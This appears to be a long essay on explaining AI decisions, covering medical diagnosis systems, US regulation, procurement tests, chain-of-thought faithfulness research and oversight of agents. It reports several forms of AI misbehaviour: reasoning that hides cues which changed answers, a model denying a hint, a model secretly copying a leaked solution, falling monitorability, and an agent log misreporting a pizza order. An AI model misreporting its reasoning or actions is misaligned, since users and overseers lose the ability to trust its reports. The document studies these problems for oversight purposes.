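In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. According to Park (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, the system was right in 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Generalist physicians were right in 22 per cent without references and in 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches. On US emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

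With a gap this large, a doctor's freedom to overrule the system can do harm. Out of 100 such cases, the system gets 17 wrong. Suppose that when a doctor overrules a wrong diagnosis, she finds the right one 36 per cent of the time, which is a generous assumption because those cases are probably harder than average. Overruling a wrong diagnosis then gains 0.36 correct diagnoses on average, while overruling a right one loses one. To avoid lowering accuracy, she has to overrule nearly three wrong diagnoses for every right one. If she catches 9 of the 17 mistakes, she can reject at most 3 of the 83 correct diagnoses before accuracy falls on average.

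To make that possible, an explanation would have to separate good advice from bad very sharply, and none of the trials described above comes close to showing that explanations can do this. For cases like these, the study supports London's view. Doctors might do better to use the system's reasoning to check facts, such as whether it misread a test result, than to weigh its conclusion against their own.

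A hospital still shouldn't buy the system based on its 83 per cent score. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes. Park also reports the objection that specialists or teams, not generalists, normally handle such cases. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, so the results don't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. Microsoft has begun a clinical study with the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study will give that hospital the local evidence it needs as a client, but it will give other hospitals rather less.

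Utah is trying another way of establishing trust without explanation. It has authorised Nolla Health to let an AI issue initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on physicians check a weekly sample.

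This is close to a requirement for warranted trust, since people depend on the system more as evidence of its quality accumulates. If the AI makes no serious mistakes with the 100 patients in the first stage, that suggests a serious-mistake rate below 3 per cent, because at 3 per cent the chance of 100 patients in a row without one would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. No serious mistakes after 500 patients suggests a rate below 0.6 per cent.

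That calculation assumes the physicians notice every mistake. If they miss half of them, the true error rate could be nearly 6 per cent even if they find no mistakes in the first stage. The trials on over-reliance suggest that people who approve one sensible prescription after another will miss some mistakes. Utah could measure how many the physicians miss by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to their queue and counting how many they reject, so long as someone stops those prescriptions from reaching patients.

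The weekly samples will find rare problems slowly. If the AI errs with one patient in 200 and physicians check 20 a week, they will see a mistake about once every ten weeks. That delay is tolerable for acne creams, because most of their harms are mild and reversible, but it would not be for cancer drugs. Updating the AI also makes its past record a less reliable guide to its performance, so a careful specification would require the system to return to an earlier stage after any major change.

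### What American rules let a doctor review

American law uses explanation as a way for software to avoid regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't treat software for health professionals as a device if it meets four criteria. The last of these is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

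- the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients
- the inputs it needs, why they matter and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of its method, its data and the results of its validation
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

This list is good because it contains what the clinicians asked for in the interviews and includes the inputs, which a doctor needs to know to avoid counting the same fever twice. The FDA expects this information even if the software is complex or proprietary.

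The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the pneumonia tool would still be reviewed as a device even if it explained its results. Software for urgent decisions is also excluded, because the doctor wouldn't have time to check the basis for its advice. A tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from ordinary records can be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours can't. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, regardless of any explanation it provides.

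The weakness is the assumption that clinicians who can review a recommendation won't rely on it. Clinicians in the experiments could review the heatmaps, but the biased models still misled them. The FDA discusses automation bias mainly as a reason to exclude urgent decisions, and says only that developers "may need" to test usability "in some cases". Meanwhile, more software now qualifies for lighter regulation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the January changes as allowing more products onto the market without prior review.

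A second set of rules covers electronic health records. Since January 2025, suppliers of certified record software have had to disclose 31 facts about the predictive tools they offer, such as who funded a tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), this "model card" had to be in plain language and accessible from within the software. The health department's technology office, ONC, has now abolished the duty, effective 28 December 2026.

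Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance was expensive, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and settled for removing 14, but it went ahead with abolishing the cards even though a large majority of public comments opposed the change.

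Some of those comments identified the flaw in ONC's reasoning. Hospitals' purchasing, safety and governance teams used the cards. The rule had addressed a global explanation to end users, who mostly need local ones. ONC then judged it by whether end users read it, and hospitals lose the information as a result. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 facts in their purchase contracts, which large hospitals can probably do more easily than small ones.

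### Putting reliance into a contract

A hospital that has to write its own terms can include tests of what its doctors do, which the model card did not cover. The table gives invented terms for the pneumonia tool.

| For whom | Requirement | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The supplier shall report accuracy on the hospital's own past cases, by age, sex and X-ray machine | Of 2,000 past X-rays, the tool is right about at least 90% overall and 85% in every group |
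| Doctor | The tool shall show, with each result, any known weakness that applies to this patient | On average, 30 doctors overrule at least 28 of 40 wrong results and accept at least 150 of 160 right ones |
| Patient | The doctor shall be able to tell the patient what part the tool played | After a consultation, 18 of 20 patients can say whether the doctor agreed with the tool |

The 40 wrong results have to come from a larger collection, because a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time would make only about 20 mistakes in 200 ordinary cases. Doctors may become more suspicious than usual when a fifth of the results are wrong, so they probably score better in the trial than they would on the ward.

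As in the test of the air traffic tool, a second group should work without the warnings. The hospital could add a third group that gets false warnings. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test like this, in which researchers shuffled the explanations for ten insulin doses without telling the doctors. If doctors do equally well with shuffled explanations, they aren't using the content.

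After the purchase, the hospital should record when doctors overrule the tool and who turned out to be right. Medicare's pilot of AI for approving treatments in advance shows why such records are useful. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the share rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed the rest. Some of these reversals may not reflect mistakes by the AI, because it may have left doubtful requests to people. If doctors overrule a tool in none of 1,000 cases, either the tool is perfect or the doctors have stopped checking, and the hospital needs the later diagnoses to find out which.

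## Language models that explain their own answers

The heatmaps in the medical trials came from a separate calculation on the diagnostic model. A language model doesn't need such a tool, because it can write a fluent explanation of almost anything on request, including its own answers. But it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, and nothing ensures that the explanation reports what caused the answer.

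Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant built on a language model to find a washing machine for under 600 euros. The assistant recommends one and explains that it has the best energy rating. The machine does have the best rating, but the assistant may have picked it because the shop listed it first, and might have recommended another machine if that one had been at the top of the list.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

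An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader, without being faithful to what produced the output. The tenant can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but someone has to reorder the shop's list and see whether the recommendation changes to judge faithfulness.

Besides explaining an answer afterwards, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is more likely to be faithful than a later explanation because the model uses it to produce the answer, but it may leave out things that influenced the answer. According to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. It can also be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

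### Testing with a planted cue

The standard test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer, for example B.
2. Ask again, but add a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model's answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges that the cue influenced the answer.

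The faithfulness rate is how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a cue that changed its answer. If a cue changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of them, the rate is 25 per cent.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer systematically changed models' answers but never appeared in their explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that the question contained no hint, although a hint had changed its answer.

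Young then tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the cue in 70 per cent of these cases, but the rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent and had little to do with their size. The table shows the results for the five cues that consisted of added text, counted in two ways.

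| What the cue stated | Reasoning depends on the cue, according to a judge | Reasoning mentions the cue, or a panel finds that it depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

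The judge, another language model, checked whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The other method accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. Reasoning that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as independently calculated could pass the phrase search and fail with the judge. For the professor cue, the two methods' results differed by 43 percentage points.

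The wording of the cues may matter just as much. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent for faithfulness in Chen and colleagues' test and 75 per cent in Young's, which used more explicit cues. A contract that requires "90 per cent faithfulness" therefore means little unless it also specifies the cues and the method of counting.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for key phrases. About 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. This matters if a company can read the reasoning but shows its customers only the answer. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, however, because they were instructed to select an answer, not to explain it.

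Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a test closer to ordinary work. Anthropic gave models programming tasks and left the solution somewhere in the files, for example in an earlier version of the code. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. The sample was small, so the test can't rank recent models reliably. A colleague reviewing the solution would want to know that the model copied it, though a user who only wants the program to work may not mind.

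### What the cue test misses

An explanation can omit a cue and still be accurate about everything it includes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. This is fair for short explanations, since no explanation lists every influence. The argument is less convincing when the cue changed the answer, because the explanation then omits the fact that mattered most.

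Chance can also distort the results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. If a model switches from answer B by chance and picks one of the three other options at random, it will choose the cue's answer a third of the time. The test then counts its reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning the cue, even though the cue had no influence. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions to make such matches rarer.

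Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that planted cues stop misleading models as they improve, so the test has fewer cases to measure. A high-quality model could then pass because the cues no longer affect it, even though its explanations of ordinary answers remain untested.

### Why unfaithful explanations can still be useful

Mayne and colleagues propose judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model sees this answer and has to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

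(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped the observer more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outsider lacks.

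But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although someone who had read only the first explanation would have had no reason to expect this.

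The observers were language models, so the scores don't measure how much the explanations would help a doctor or a loan officer. People who can predict a system's output may still miss its mistakes, as in the experiment with apartment prices.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that how much a reader can detect from the reasoning matters more than whether it is faithful, which is unnecessary for most practical purposes. For example, if the shopping assistant's reasoning includes a plan to pay without asking the tenant, a monitoring program can block the payment even if the rest of the text is unfaithful. This is a strong argument for keeping and reading the reasoning. However, reasoning that looks harmless doesn't show that there is no problem, because it may omit the problem.

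A company that relies on monitoring a model's reasoning for protection can't assume that this will still work after it changes models. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### What a self-explaining system would have to meet

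In August 2026, Leue and colleagues set out nine requirements that are more demanding. The table compares them with what a language model's own explanation can achieve.

| Requirement | Can the model's own explanation meet it? |
|---|---|
| The system can produce explanations | Yes |
| The target group understands them | Often, but someone has to test this |
| The presentation suits the group | Yes, the model can change the language, length or style |
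| The content makes sense to the group | Often, though clear content may be false |
| The explanation follows from provably correct models of the system and its context | No |
| It is correct and measurably improves understanding | Only the improvement in understanding |
| It can come before, during or after the event | Mostly, if the surrounding software allows it |
| It can cover one case or the whole system | The model can write both, but may be wrong about either |
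| Someone can model the user, the context, the system and the explanation | Only in part |

Correctness is the main obstacle, as it is for learned models in general. In Leue and colleagues' coffee machine example, one model might contain the machine's rule "refuse orders while cleaning", and a model of its context might record that cleaning lasted from 8:00 to 8:10. If the machine refused an order at 8:02, anyone can deduce the reason from these two models: it was cleaning.

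Developers have a language model's stored numbers, which determine every output it produces, but nobody can deduce from billions of numbers that the energy rating decided the choice of washing machine. Anthropic has a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, and has used it to find cases where a model left out a caveat that appeared important in its internal activity. These translations can help an investigator, but the tool is itself a trained model, so its sentences aren't proofs either.

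Leue and colleagues consider correctness achievable because they have in mind systems that engineers built from models, though they concede that a model of the context is always somewhat idealised. Their demand for provable correctness rules out everything a language model writes about its own reasons. It would also rule out most of the reasons people give for their decisions, so it seems too strict as a general definition. It is still a useful standard for the parts of a system that can meet it.

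An assistant has such parts, because ordinary software surrounds the language model. Suppose a fixed rule requires the tenant's approval for any purchase over 200 euros. The explanation "I asked because the price was 549 euros" then follows from the rule and the recorded price. Developers can therefore make the assistant's most consequential behaviour explainable by controlling it with ordinary rules instead of the model.

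### What people can check instead

In one of Leue and colleagues' examples, an ambulance driver asks a traffic system for the safest way through a junction. The system sends a route with live images so the driver can check the route. A language model's answer can also come with evidence that users can check, even if nobody can verify the model's account of its own reasoning.

A system could be required to link every factual claim to a passage that supports it. A tester can open 200 links and count how many of the passages support their claims. This shows whether the tenant should believe the energy rating, but not whether the rating caused the recommendation. For many purposes, the tenant only needs to know whether to believe the rating.

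The software that carries out an action should record it, because the model's own report may be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a web browser for its user. One participant used it to order a pizza with side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

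*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such gaps. It splits the user's goal into separate requirements, such as "the pizza is in the cart" and "the fries are in the cart". For each requirement, it records whether the agent acts as if it has met it, whether the agent's own text supports this, and whether anything returned by the website does. Every "yes" must point to a specific step in the log. In the paper's evaluations, people and language models rated explanations based on these records as more faithful than those a language model wrote directly from the log.

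The method classes a requirement as "self grounded" when only the agent's own text supports it, and counts this as consistent behaviour. That may be acceptable for a step such as choosing a file name, but for a purchase, a company should require evidence from the shop. The method also doesn't check whether the agent's final answer is correct.

A log can record which pages the assistant opened, but not which of them influenced its choice. To find out, a tester could run the task 50 times with the shop's advertisement for the recommended machine and 50 times without it, then compare the results. A list of opened pages also leaves out what the agent looked for but didn't find and which sources it never examined, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say users need to know.

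**Uncertainty.** A model's stated confidence is also a model output, but testers can check it against how often the answers are right. Of 1,000 answers to which the model assigns a 90 per cent chance of being right, about 900 should be right. The system should also decline to answer when its confidence is below a level that the client has to set.

Anthropic used a factual test in which a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p), which is above zero when p is above 50 per cent. If a wrong answer loses four points instead, the expected score is p − 4(1 − p), and p has to be above 80 per cent. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. A client for whom mistakes are especially harmful might therefore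 prefer the older model on this measure.

### The business that builds on the model

A company that builds an assistant on another company's model needs to find faults, pass audits and settle who is liable. If the assistant orders a washing machine for 900 euros, the company has to know whether the shop changed the price, the model misread it or the tenant approved it. It needs a record of the model version, the instructions, what each tool received and returned, and every approval.

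*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reports much the same view among developers of systems in which several agents work together. They considered audit logs critical for reconstructing why something unexpected had happened, and one said developers usually start thinking about transparency only when things go wrong. By then it is too late to record what the system did, so the specification has to require logs from the start.

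A complete log can still be a poor explanation. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites research in which developers found raw logs long-winded and hard to use for diagnosis. The company could test its logs by planting 20 faults and counting how many an engineer can trace to the right step within half an hour.

### The person whose agent acts

*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) argues that a user whose agent sends mail or spends money needs an explanation of the agent's actions as well as its answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what such a user needs to know: what the agent is doing, why it made a decision, which tools and inputs it used, where the user should step in, and whether an action can be undone.

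User studies support much of this list. People who tried a spreadsheet agent in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) liked seeing its work in steps, but one complained that it didn't explain why it chose one option over others. Three wanted to ask follow-up questions. A language model can easily answer these, but its answers will have the same faithfulness problems as its first explanation.

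Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 63 per cent expressed doubt about the actions that agents claimed to be taking, 74 per cent reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67 per cent looked at its reasoning or logs. These practitioners can read logs, and 59 per cent of those asked would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The study therefore provides little evidence about what less technical users need when they do grant such access.

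People soon stop reading an agent's requests for permission, which weakens the safeguard of asking before each action. Salerno and colleagues cite an approval rate of 93 per cent for permission requests from the programming agent Claude Code. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

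This creates a conflict between the business and its customer. A record of the tenant's approval may protect the company in a dispute over the 900-euro machine, even if the tenant clicked "yes" without noticing the price. The company should therefore have to show that its approval screen works. For example, 40 customers could each review ten purchases, three of which have the wrong product, seller or price. The screen would pass if they stopped at least 108 of the 120 wrong purchases and approved at least 266 of the 280 correct ones. The software should copy the price and seller from the shop's checkout page, so that the customer sees the actual details even if the model gets them wrong.

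Better displays may not be enough to help people judge an agent's work more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study with 12 participants, people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Users often defended a wrong result by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. For purchases, a simple way to cancel may protect people better than a more detailed explanation.

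An agent's emails are harder to undo than its private notes, and they affect people who never agreed to use the agent. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes a user who set up an email channel for her AI companion partly so that she wouldn't have to read its letters to real people. Another user rarely interfered with her companion's diaries but stepped in as soon as it revealed her occupation in a public forum. The study concludes that users needn't review everything an agent writes for itself, but that messages to others, public posts and purchases need to be more visible to them. To make messages more visible, an assistant could hold each one for ten minutes and show the user its exact text and recipients, without explaining why the model wrote it.
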